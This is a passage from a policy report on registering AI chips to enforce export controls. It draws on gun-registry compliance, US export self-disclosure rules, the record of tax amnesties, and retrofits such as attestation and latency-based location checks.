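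The most detailed proposal for compulsory declaration is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, but a government could adopt its declaration rules without sharing that goal. Owners would report to their own government any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would then have 120 days to give an international body a register of these chips, listing their location, type, number, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until the international body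 had certified their destruction.

Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, so this is a low threshold. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of the size their treaty bans. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also supports a low threshold, arguing that a register is cheap to manage and would make it much easier to extend oversight to the listed chips later.

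It also proposes a census of existing chips based on the makers' records. A regulator could use the same records to send each known owner a list of the chips it appears to have, for the owner to correct and return. This would save work and reach owners who had not heard of the rule.

The regulator would need reports from data center operators as well as chip owners. In a colocation data center, tenants install their own servers in rented space, and the operator may not know which chips those servers contain. The tenants could declare their chips, and the operator could declare its tenants and how much power each used. The declaration threshold should count all chips under common control, so that a company could not avoid it by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

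A US bill on the environmental impact of data centers would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency would first ask a late operator to correct the failure. After six months, it could impose a penalty based on the size of the facility and the length of the delay. A chip rule could similarly base its penalties on the number of undeclared chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, a server with eight H100s cost about $250,000, so a flat fine of $10,000 would deter few owners who had a reason to hide one.

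### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a disclosure duty on 12 November 2026, but its scope is still unclear. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency Bernama, reports that data centers will have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports only that the government is considering a law, and that the minister referred to companies planning to build data centers. A law limited to planned data centers could miss many existing chips, because 55 of the country's 117 approved projects are already operating. Even the broader version refers to imports, so it may not cover chips that arrived before the law.

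The minister narrowed the duty later that month. In a written reply quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he said it would "only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls". His ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027.

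The Malaysian government currently knows very little about the chips in the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the importers. Malaysia already requires permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, but an investment bank quoted in The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* says this has "zero impact" on data centers that keep their chips where they are.

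Johari said that some tenants rented space in data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Six days later he said he had not seen documents proving this, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Officials planned to look for such exports in customs records. They could have compared those records with a register of chips by serial number, if one had existed.

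It is not clear that Malaysia's planned law will create a chip registry. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. If operators report only their total number of chips, an operator could ship out 1,000 restricted chips, install 1,000 older ones and report the same number as before.

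Power use is a weak substitute. With servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s at full load draw roughly 14 megawatts. If a tenant has declared 10,000 but its space draws only 2 megawatts, an inspector should visit, although the chips may be waiting for installation. Low use is also common. EdgeProp's *Malaysia's data centres using only half approved power water capacity says minister* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centers drew 1,102 of their 2,050 approved megawatts in April 2026.

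### How many guns owners registered

Canada ran the largest of these gun registries. A 1995 law extended registration, already required for handguns, to ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. By 2011 the register held about 7.8 million firearms, roughly 7.1 million of them long guns. A government survey around 2000 had suggested that Canadians owned 7.9 million guns, which would mean nearly all were registered. But the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated the total at 12.7 million in 2017. If that figure was also right for 2011, only about 60 percent were registered.

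The cost did lasting political damage to the program. The government had promised in 1995 that fees would cover all but C$2 million of it. The Auditor General reported in 2002 that the program, which also licensed gun owners, would cost more than C$1 billion within a few years. Officials had to correct large numbers of faulty applications, and they kept changing the computer system. Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. By then most of the money had been spent, and police estimated that ending long-gun registration would save only a few million dollars a year.

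In 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, New York and Connecticut banned sales of many semiautomatic rifles, which their laws called assault weapons, and let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. In New York, 23,847 people registered 44,485 weapons. The usual estimate of the number held in the state is about one million, but it came from the gun industry, and nobody has an independent count. In Connecticut, owners registered about 50,000. The Hartford Courant reported in 2014 that estimates of the number left unregistered ranged from around 50,000 to 350,000.

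In 2023 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided that most pistols with a stabilizing brace, an attachment that many owners rested against the shoulder, counted as short-barreled rifles under the law. It gave owners until the end of May to register them for free and received about 255,000 applications. ATF had estimated that there were 3 million braces, while the Congressional Research Service cited estimates of 10 million to 40 million. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in 2024.

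Illinois banned sales of assault weapons in January 2023 and required owners to report theirs by the start of 2024. By that date, about 29,000 people had reported some 69,000 guns. They made up 1.2 percent of the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners, but most license holders probably had nothing to report. In a 2021 national survey by the economist William English, about 30 percent of gun owners said they had owned an AR-15 or a similar rifle. If the same share applied in Illinois, about 720,000 people should have filed, and about 4 percent of them did. The number required to file may well be lower, because parts of the state had restricted these guns for years.

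| Registry | Registered | Estimated number held | Share registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, all guns, by 2011 | 7.8 million | 7.9 million to 12.7 million | 60 percent to nearly all |
| Connecticut, from 2013 | About 50,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | 13 to 50 percent |
| New York, from 2013 | 44,485 | About 1 million | About 4 percent |
| US pistol braces, 2023 | About 255,000 applications | 3 million to 40 million | 0.6 to 9 percent |
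| Illinois, from 2023 | About 29,000 owners | Perhaps 720,000 owners | About 4 percent of owners |

Some of the unregistered guns were legal. Owners in New York could alter a rifle so that the law no longer covered it, or sell it out of state. ATF also let people remove the brace or fit a longer barrel, and court orders protected members of several gun groups from the rule. The American shares therefore understate compliance by an unknown amount.

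Canada may have had a much better result because its law covered nearly every gun and still let owners sell a registered rifle to anyone with a license. In New York and Connecticut, by contrast, registration was a condition for keeping a type of gun that the state had just banned from sale. Canada also had a licensing system that let the police contact known owners, and a different political culture, so the effect of the law's design is hard to isolate. Still, governments would do well not to introduce a chip register together with a ban on selling the chips.

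### Haynes and the National Firearms Act

A duty to declare creates a problem when the holder would be confessing to a crime. The US Supreme Court addressed this in a 1968 case about the National Firearms Act.

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 to restrict weapons associated with gangsters, including machine guns, silencers and sawed-off shotguns. It taxed each sale at $200, more than many of these weapons cost. People who possessed one also had to register it unless they had acquired it through a properly taxed and recorded sale, so the duty to register fell mainly on people who had broken the law when they made or acquired the weapon.

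Miles Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered sawed-off shotgun. He argued that the Fifth Amendment barred the government from compelling him to register it, because registering would have given the government evidence against him. In *Haynes v. United States* the Supreme Court agreed, seven to one, and held that this privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defense to charges of failing to register a weapon or possessing an unregistered one. A person who had lawfully bought a machine gun had no such defense, because registration would not have incriminated him.

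Congress rewrote the Act later that year. The maker, importer or seller now had to register a weapon, and the recipient could not lawfully take it until the government approved the transfer. Prosecutors could not use information from a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offense, but they could prosecute someone for lying on the form. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *United States v. Freed* in 1971.

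Under the new system, someone who already held a weapon unlawfully had no ordinary way to register it. Congress therefore provided a single amnesty, from 2 November to 1 December 1968, during which anyone could register such a weapon without paying the tax or facing prosecution for having it. Owners registered roughly 60,000 weapons. Nobody knows how many others existed, so nobody can tell whether this was a good result. The law lets the government declare further amnesties, but the government has never held another general one.

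In 1986 Congress prohibited civilians from owning any machine gun that had not been lawfully registered by 19 May of that year. About 176,000 machine guns on the register can still be sold to private buyers. A registered M16 cost around $1,000 in the mid-1980s and now sells for $30,000 or more, while consumer prices have roughly tripled. Most of the gun's value now comes from its registration, so owners have a strong reason to keep their papers in order.

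A closed register of old AI chips would not raise prices like this, because buyers could always get newer chips. Registering a chip would instead preserve the resale value it would lose if undeclared.

The *Haynes* defense would also be less of an obstacle for chips. The Supreme Court has long held that the privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals but not corporations. A cloud company with diverted H100s could not refuse to declare them on this ground, although a person who owned smuggled servers in his own name might. A duty that covered every chip owner would also be easier to defend than the 1934 law, which singled out people who were probably guilty of a crime. Smugglers may still not confess even if the duty is valid, which is why governments have offered reduced penalties, for instance to people with hidden bank accounts.

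### Why owners do not register

Gun owners who refuse to register often say they fear the government will later use the list to take their guns. This has happened. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, banned many semiautomatic rifles in 1991 and wrote to registered owners telling them to give up those rifles. In 2020 Canada banned about 1,500 gun models, including the AR-15, which owners had been required to register.

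Chip owners could reasonably have the same fear. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* presents easier future oversight as an advantage of registration, and Scher and colleagues would use their register to put chips under monitoring and to move small clusters into supervised facilities. A government could limit by law how it uses the declarations, as Congress did in 1968, but a later government could change that law. A promise to compensate owners for any later restriction might be more convincing.

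Other owners do not know about the rule, or do not realize that it covers what they own. This was a particular risk with the brace rule, because the owners had bought an accessory that ATF had earlier treated as legal. Among chip owners, this problem is most likely to affect small companies and universities with used servers. The notices based on makers' records would reach first buyers, but resellers would have to help find later owners.

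Fees explain little of the low compliance with gun registries. New York registered weapons free of charge, ATF waived the $200 tax, and Canada eventually waived its fees for long guns. Time and privacy may have mattered more. Expense is also unlikely to be the main obstacle to declaring chips, since a data center already needs an inventory to run its servers. Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and he recommends a secure reporting channel. Declaring only the chips, without naming who rents them, would avoid much of this problem but would be less useful for enforcing the remote access rule.

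The last reason is that owners do not expect to be caught. New York had no list of who had bought rifles before 2013, so the police were unlikely to identify an owner who did not register unless they found the gun for some other reason. Several county sheriffs also said they would not enforce the law.

By contrast, several outside parties have reason to track a large company's chips. Its auditors check that the equipment in its accounts exists, its insurer wants to know what it is covering, and Nvidia has records of the chips it repairs under warranty. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its GPUs, and a lender that may have to seize chips needs to know which ones and where they are. A company that left 5,000 chips off its declaration would have to hide them from these parties too, or rely on nobody comparing their records with the declaration.

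So most large owners would probably oppose a declaration law while legislators debated it and obey it once it passed. But a large owner will not necessarily comply. Megaspeed, the company with about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for, was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A small firm that bought four used servers with its own cash may have no lender, outside auditor or contact with Nvidia, so its risk of detection may be as low as a New York rifle owner's was.

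### Share of owners and share of chips

Because a few companies own most AI chips, a register can miss most owners and still include most chips. Suppose a country has one million H100s, divided among 4,500 owners as in the table. The numbers are invented, but they roughly follow the reasons above, with smaller owners less likely to comply.

| Type of owner | Owners | Chips per owner | Share that declare | Owners declaring | Chips declared |
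|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 8,000 | 98 percent | 98 | 784,000 |
| Medium | 400 | 400 | 60 percent | 240 | 96,000 |
| Small | 4,000 | 10 | 10 percent | 400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 4,500 | | | 738 | 884,000 |

The two rates are:

share of owners = 738 / 4,500 = 16 percent

share of chips = 884,000 / 1,000,000 = 88 percent

If every owner had the same number of chips, the share of owners who declared would equal the share of chips declared. Gun registries are closer to that case. People who registered weapons in New York had fewer than two each on average, so a low response from owners left most of the guns unrecorded.

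Scher and colleagues propose that governments register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Using a statistical distribution fitted to known clusters, they project that governments would register most of the chips long before most of the clusters. They acknowledge that this schedule would give some states more time to hide chips.

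The example also shows why the number of owners who file is a poor target. If an advertising campaign raised the share of small owners who declare from 10 to 50 percent, another 1,600 owners would file. The share of all owners who declare would rise to 52 percent, but the register would gain only 16,000 chips, as many as are held by the two large owners that failed to declare.

A threshold of 16 chips would make the figures look even better because it would exempt all the small owners. Of the owners required to file, 68 percent would have done so, declaring 92 percent of the chips covered by the rule. But the register would hold 4,000 fewer chips than before.

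Suppose, finally, that 30,000 of the million chips had been diverted, matching Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 3 percent, and that nobody declared them. The diverted chips would make up about a quarter of the 116,000 undeclared chips. The authority would still have to find the undeclared chips, but more than half of them would belong to 160 medium-sized owners.

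## Amnesty and the record of tax disclosure programs

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought 20 used AI servers from a dealer in 2025, with proper invoices, and learned a year later that an earlier seller had exported them under a false customer name. The company did nothing wrong when it bought the servers, but declaring them now would reveal to the authorities that it holds illegally exported goods. Holders who knew what they were buying have even more to lose. Governments have often offered amnesties to tax evaders in a similar position, and economists have measured the results.

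### General Prohibition Ten

The company's problem comes from General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *Part 736*. It bars anyone from buying, storing, using, selling, financing or servicing an item covered by US export rules while knowing that someone has violated those rules in connection with it. The list doesn't include possession, but an owner who may not store, use or sell a server has few lawful options. BIS's *Part 764* applies the same prohibition to foreign companies. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil penalties and cut a company off from American goods, and the government can confiscate goods it seizes.

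Whether the holder of a diverted server is breaking the law depends on what it knows. A company can run the server lawfully for a year and start breaking the law on the day it reads about the server in an indictment. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the server was diverted, so owners can't safely ignore obvious signs. Even so, a company that has never looked into its servers' history is often in a better legal position than one that has. This gives owners a reason not to investigate, which makes a register harder to build.

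The prohibition also extends beyond smuggled Nvidia chips. In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned that certain Huawei Ascend chips were probably developed or made in violation of US controls, and that companies using them risked enforcement. An owner who declared such chips to a register that American officials could read might supply evidence against itself. Declaring servers that suppliers shipped to Malaysia for Chinese renters in 2024 could carry the same risk, if BIS is right that those exports were already illegal.

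### How self-disclosure works

A company that thinks it has violated the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure. It first sends BIS's enforcement office a short notification, with its senior management's approval. For a significant violation, it then has 180 days to deliver a full account that names everyone involved and gives the quantity and value of the goods. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years of transactions. The disclosure earns no credit if a US agency has already learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry.

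BIS treats disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a higher one. It normally closes minor cases, such as paperwork errors, within 60 days with a warning or no action. Diverting AI chips would rarely qualify as a minor violation. In significant cases, BIS investigates and can bring charges or refer the company to prosecutors despite the disclosure.

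A company that discloses a violation must still ask BIS separately for permission to keep using, storing or repairing the goods involved. If BIS agrees, those activities stop being violations, but the company remains liable for what it did before. According to BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, a holder who has broken no rule can make the same request, and BIS will not classify the report as a self-disclosure if the holder objects. An owner who wants to send the goods back to the United States only has to notify BIS.

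The best recent example is the settlement that BIS (2026) announced in June 2026 with the German engineering company Bosch, which had sent Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors, rather than AI chips, over four years without the required licenses. Bosch came forward before finishing its own investigation, according to Mondaq's *Justice Department Declination Of Prosecution Reinforces Positive Impact Of Self-Disclosure*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS halved its penalty calculation, which left a fine of $36.2 million, or half the value of the goods.

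The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch. Under a policy it adopted in March 2026, the department will normally decline to prosecute a company that discloses, cooperates, fixes the problem and gives up its profits (Mondaq, *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination*). It had previously offered less leniency for export offenses (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026, *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*). Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, but the department suspended most of it. BIS credited the remaining $3.6 million against its own fine, so Bosch paid the government about $36 million in total.

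Two other cases help show how much disclosure can reduce a penalty. The German company Exyte disclosed that its Chinese affiliate had arranged deliveries worth $2.85 million to SMIC, a restricted Chinese chipmaker. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* puts the fine at $1.5 million, against a legal maximum of $5.7 million, or twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, paid $252.5 million over shipments to SMIC worth about half that amount, $126 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. A commentator quoted by Kharon took that penalty as a sign of what BIS will seek when there is "no real mitigation".

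Bosch and Exyte paid about half the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid about twice. Disclosure probably explains only part of the difference, since BIS's account of Applied Materials describes a planned effort to route equipment through South Korea. Half the value is still a large penalty for companies that came forward. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, warns that companies may prefer to handle violations internally if the government becomes more aggressive about penalizing those that disclose.

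### Why a good-faith buyer may stay silent

The Malaysian company would not expect a fine like Bosch's, because it did not take part in the illegal export. Its main worry is losing the use of its servers. BIS says review times vary, and the company is not allowed to run the servers during the review. Twenty servers hold 160 H100s. If each rents for $2 an hour around the clock, a three-month wait costs about $690,000.

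The company also can't be sure how BIS will answer. BIS considers the licensing policy that applied to the original violation, so it has little reason to approve chips that it would have refused to license. Reporting the servers also establishes that the company knows about the violation, which Torres Law (2020) lists as a risk of disclosure because that knowledge can create liability for later violations. The report would have to identify the dealer, who may be the company's best source of hardware.

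Managers also have reason to worry for themselves, because the Justice Department's decision on Bosch does not protect individuals. The department can reopen the case if new information emerges. Under BIS's rules, the disclosure procedure gives nobody enforceable rights. If a good-faith buyer does not yet know enough for a sale to be illegal, a lawyer could reasonably advise selling the servers before asking too many questions.

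### When disclosure pays

A holder who cares only about money should disclose when

A < pF + (D − H)

Here A is the cost of the amnesty, p is the chance of detection, and F is everything the holder loses if the authorities find the chips. D is what the chips are worth to the holder after disclosure, and H is what they are worth hidden. D and H differ because hidden chips are harder to repair and to sell openly.

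Suppose the holder of a $250,000 server would lose twice its price, or $500,000, if caught, and that the chance of detection is 10 percent. The server is worth $150,000 hidden and $200,000 once registered. If the holder may keep it, the right-hand side is

0.10 × 500,000 + (200,000 − 150,000) = $100,000

The holder should accept any amnesty that costs less than $100,000. If the amnesty requires surrendering the server without payment, D is zero:

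0.10 × 500,000 + (0 − 150,000) = −$100,000

Now the government would have to pay the holder more than $100,000 to come forward. A free amnesty with surrender works only if the chance of detection exceeds 30 percent, which is probably higher than most smugglers expect.

Both the penalty and the chance of detection may be rising. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are increasing and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Congress increased BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

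The holder's decision also depends on whether there will be another amnesty. Suppose today's amnesty costs $40,000. If the holder waits two years, it runs a 4 percent risk of detection, but earns an extra $30,000 from customers it would have to turn away after disclosing. The authority will then begin to compare its register with the maker's records, which raises the risk to 20 percent. With no second amnesty, the expected cost of waiting is

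0.04 × 500,000 + 0.96 × 0.20 × 500,000 − 30,000 = $86,000

This is more than $40,000, so the holder discloses now. If it is certain that the government will repeat the offer in two years, the cost of waiting becomes

0.04 × 500,000 + 0.96 × 40,000 − 30,000 = $28,400

and the holder waits. With these numbers, waiting pays if the holder thinks a second amnesty at the same price is at least 80 percent likely. It stops paying, even if the second amnesty is certain, once the price of that amnesty rises above about $52,000.

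### Revenue now and compliance later

The money a tax amnesty raises in its first year is easy to count, but some of it is tax that the authorities would have collected anyway. Katherine Baer and Eric Le Borgne's review for the International Monetary Fund, *Tax Amnesties* (2008), concluded that successful programs were the exception and that governments could usually get the same benefits by improving their tax administration. James Alm and William Beck's *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run* (1993) compared tax collections before and after Colorado's 1985 amnesty and found no lasting effect on their level or growth.

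Indonesia's amnesty of 2016–17 drew large declarations but produced no obvious lasting gain in tax revenue. Taxpayers paid 2 to 10 percent of the assets they declared, with the lowest rates for those who came forward early and kept their money in Indonesia or brought it home. Nearly a million people and companies declared about $365 billion, equal to some 40 percent of the country's annual output. The government collected about $10 billion, but tax revenue stayed at around 10 percent of output in the following years.

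Most of the declared assets were already in Indonesia. The government had hoped owners would bring home 1,000 trillion rupiah, then about $75 billion, but they brought only about 15 percent of that. Owners were evidently much more willing to report assets than to move them, so a chip amnesty that requires them to ship their servers elsewhere may have low participation.

Argentina's 2016 amnesty revealed about $117 billion, or 21 percent of annual output, and raised close to $10 billion. Amnesties in 2009 and 2013 had each brought out only a few billion dollars. Another, in 2024–25, charged nothing on declarations of up to $100,000, or on larger amounts if the owner left the money in special accounts or approved investments for long enough. People declared more than $20 billion, much of it in cash.

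The American programs for offshore accounts were less generous. From 2009, people with hidden foreign accounts could avoid prosecution by paying back taxes, interest and a penalty based on their highest balance. By the time the main program closed in 2018, 56,000 taxpayers had paid $11.1 billion, according to the Internal Revenue Service. Another 65,000 had used a cheaper procedure for people who said their failure to report was not deliberate.

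Niels Johannesen and colleagues, in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2020), used tax records to study the wider enforcement campaign against undeclared offshore accounts. They estimated that the campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion and raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. That yearly gain is small compared with the $11.1 billion collected through the disclosure programs, but it is better evidence of lasting compliance. Most of these people began reporting their accounts without joining a disclosure program or admitting anything about earlier years.

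Holders of diverted chips might enter the serial numbers in a new register without disclosing the diversion. Some would be caught because the maker's records would show that the chips had originally gone to another customer. The authority should decide in advance how to treat such entries. Prosecuting these holders would quickly discourage others from registering, while accepting every entry would amount to an unconditional amnesty.

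In *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (2021), Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila-Mahecha studied a Colombian program that taxed hidden wealth at 10 to 13 percent when people reported it between 2015 and 2017. Taxpayers disclosed assets worth about 1.7 percent of GDP, and roughly two-fifths of the richest 0.01 percent took part. Participants also paid more tax afterwards. The program is relevant to AI chips because hidden wealth, like the chips, belonged mostly to a few large holders.

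### New information for the authorities

In the more successful programs, tax evaders had reason to think the authorities would soon learn about their accounts from someone else. In February 2009, the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans evade taxes and agreed to pay $780 million. That summer, Switzerland agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. The list was not public, so far more people had reason to worry than were on it. About 15,000 taxpayers had come forward by the October deadline.

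In Colombia, the new information came from the Panama Papers, a law firm's files that journalists published in April 2016. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha found that people named in the leak became much more likely to disclose. Argentina's 2016 amnesty took place shortly before its tax authority was due to start receiving account data automatically from dozens of countries. That probably explains much of the difference from the 2009 and 2013 amnesties, although a new government had also just lifted currency controls.

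Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *Amazing Grace* (1990), Alm, McKee and Beck had volunteers earn money, report income and face random audits. Compliance fell after an amnesty, but it rose when stricter enforcement followed the amnesty.

Argentina's later program is a partial exception. Foreign banks could not report the cash that people kept at home. The program attracted these people because it let them deposit their dollars and spend them openly. In the formula, it worked mainly by raising D, while bank data raises p. A chip amnesty could raise both by making registered chips easier to repair and resell, and hidden ones easier to find.

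For AI chips, the nearest equivalent to bank data would come from matching the maker's delivery and repair records against data center operators' declarations. Customs records and lists of importers, such as the one Malaysia has requested from the United States, would add to this evidence. Insiders eligible for whistleblower rewards are another source. The best time for an amnesty is after the government has announced these checks but before it runs them. If the government has no new source of information, even a generous amnesty is unlikely to achieve much.

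Banks know their current customers, but Nvidia often doesn't know who holds its chips now. The match would therefore identify missing chips more often than it identified their holders. That may still worry holders, who don't know how much the authority has found out.

### Fairness and repetition

People who obeyed the law can reasonably object to an amnesty. A cloud company that refused to buy servers without a documented history may have lost business to a rival that bought them, and would now see the government forgive that rival. Charging a fee for amnesty can remove some of the rival's advantage. However, good-faith buyers usually paid the market price and gained nothing from the diversion, so the fee should fall on buyers who knew about it or ignored clear warnings.

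An amnesty can also encourage later violations. Dominika Langenmayr, in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2017), found signs that the 2009 American program increased offshore evasion, because people who hid money could now count on paying less if they came forward. Her evidence is indirect, since it comes from bank deposits in tax havens, but a smuggler deciding whether to buy restricted chips would presumably make the same calculation.

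Governments struggle to keep promises that an amnesty will be the last. Indonesian officials presented the 2016 program as a one-time opportunity, then opened another in 2022, which collected about 61 trillion rupiah (roughly $4 billion). When legislators proposed a third, the finance minister objected in 2025 that taxpayers would learn from repeated amnesties that they could break the rules and wait for the next one.

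A government that repeats an amnesty can at least raise the penalty each time. The main American penalty rose from 20 percent of the highest balance in 2009 to 25 percent in 2011 and 27.5 percent in 2012. In 2014 it reached 50 percent for customers of certain banks that were under investigation or had settled. People who had come forward early could see that they had chosen well. For chips, a better plan would be a single amnesty followed by ordinary self-disclosure, which should always carry a higher penalty than the amnesty did.

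### The terms of a chip amnesty

Export law already has a model for amnesty. In 1990 the United States waived General Prohibition Ten for some goods in East Germany. After it ended its embargo on Libya in 2004, companies asked for the same treatment so they could repair American equipment that others had shipped there illegally. In its *Revision of Export and Reexport Restrictions on Libya* (2005), BIS refused a "general amnesty", which it thought would harm future export controls, and adopted a narrower rule.

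That rule, which is still in the regulations, divides the equipment by sensitivity. A company may use or service the less sensitive items, but within 90 days of first working on them it must report what it knows about how they reached Libya. More sensitive items require a license, and BIS looks favorably on applications for civilian uses but generally refuses those for military or police uses. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* states that anyone who took part in the original illegal export must use ordinary self-disclosure instead.

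A chip amnesty could use much of this, but the circumstances are less favorable. The United States was relaxing its controls on East Germany and Libya, so many of the goods no longer mattered much, whereas the most capable AI chips are still strictly controlled.

The full amnesty should go to buyers who did not know about the diversion when they paid. They would have to show an invoice, proof of payment and a record of any checks they made. Companies that knew could receive a reduced penalty, while those that organized the diversion could use only self-disclosure. As with an exemption, only chips acquired before the announcement should qualify. Innocent and knowing buyers will be hard to tell apart, and a dealer can easily backdate an invoice, so the authority should compare these documents with bank records in large cases.

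A good-faith owner in Malaysia should normally be able to keep its servers if it registers them and accepts location checks. The owner and the companies that repair the servers would also need permission under General Prohibition Ten, because otherwise nobody could lawfully service them. If the government won't let the servers stay, it could let the owner ship them to the United States and sell them there. BIS already allows such returns after notification, but the amnesty should promise that officials will not seize the servers on arrival. The owner would then keep most of their value, which would make disclosure far more attractive than if it had to surrender them without payment.

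Protection from prosecution would require commitments from both BIS and the Justice Department, which makes its own decisions about criminal cases. The protection should also cover employees who prepare the declaration. In the earlier example, even a 5 percent chance of a $500,000 penalty adds $25,000 to the price of the amnesty. The chip's host country may also have laws against false customs papers, in which case its prosecutors would have to agree too.

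The authority should not use a declaration against the person who made it, unless the declaration is false. Congress gave people who registered guns similar protection in 1968. The authority should still be free to use the information against suppliers, since a list of dealers may be more useful to it than the chips. Some holders will stay silent to protect a dealer, but an amnesty that concealed the dealers' names would do little to stop further diversion.

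Later governments can also make disclosure more expensive than it first appeared. In 2019, three years after Argentina's large amnesty, a new government raised the wealth tax to as much as 2.25 percent on assets abroad, and people who had declared foreign accounts had to pay it. The 2024 law offered people who prepaid their wealth tax a guarantee of stable rates until 2038. A chip amnesty could similarly promise that registration alone will not be grounds for seizing a chip, but for a shorter period, such as the four years or so in which a chip is most useful.

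An amnesty will have the least effect in China, where most smuggled chips presumably are. The chance of detection there is low, and penalties are hard to collect from a company with no business abroad. A restricted chip may also be worth more in China than anywhere it could lawfully go. Beijing has told Chinese companies to ignore certain US sanctions, and the commentator quoted by Kharon expects this to make them less willing to cooperate. Letting Chinese companies keep the chips would also defeat the purpose of the export controls.

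The United States could still offer Chinese holders leniency for identifying their suppliers, and a few with large foreign businesses might accept. But the amnesty would mostly serve owners in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, who may need more American hardware and whose governments can inspect them. It could lead owners to declare many chips whose whereabouts are unknown, and some that were diverted without the current owner's knowledge. It would recover few of the several hundred thousand chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already taken to China.

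## Retrofits and registration benefits

An amnesty can let a company keep its servers in return for location checks only if the servers' chips support those checks. An owner can install monitoring software on a running server in minutes, but some checks depend on chip components that can't be added after manufacture.

### What an owner can add to a running server

The cheapest addition is a software agent, a program that reads the serial numbers and condition of the chips in a server and sends reports to an outside service. It can run on nearly any server with an internet connection. However, the owner controls the server and can alter the program, feed it false data or leave it off some machines.

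Attestation makes false reports harder, because an owner who alters the agent still can't forge the chip's signature. It works only if the manufacturer built a signing key into the chip. A software update could put a key on an older server, but the owner might be able to copy that key to another machine.

A signed reply also makes a timed location check possible. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

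d ≤ 150 × t

where d is the distance in kilometers and t is the delay in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A reply after 20 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be in China or on a slow network in Malaysia. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

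Seals and cameras work with chips of any age. An inspector can put a numbered seal across a server's case and come back later to see whether anyone has broken it. But technicians open servers to replace failed parts, so someone trustworthy would have to reseal them after each repair. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras to reduce the number of visits. The cameras would have to avoid revealing what the cluster was computing while showing that nobody had touched it.

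The most demanding retrofit is a separate security module with its own key. A module plugged into a server proves only that the module is there, since the owner could move the AI chips and leave it behind. An installer would have to enclose the module and the chips together so that separating them would leave evidence.

No retrofit can put a factory key inside an old chip. Software alone also cannot reliably make an old chip stop working when a permit expires, because the owner can refuse or remove the update.

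### Fleet Intelligence and the chips it supports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a software agent of this kind. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service that would help data centers find overheating chips, wasted power and faulty parts. The company made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

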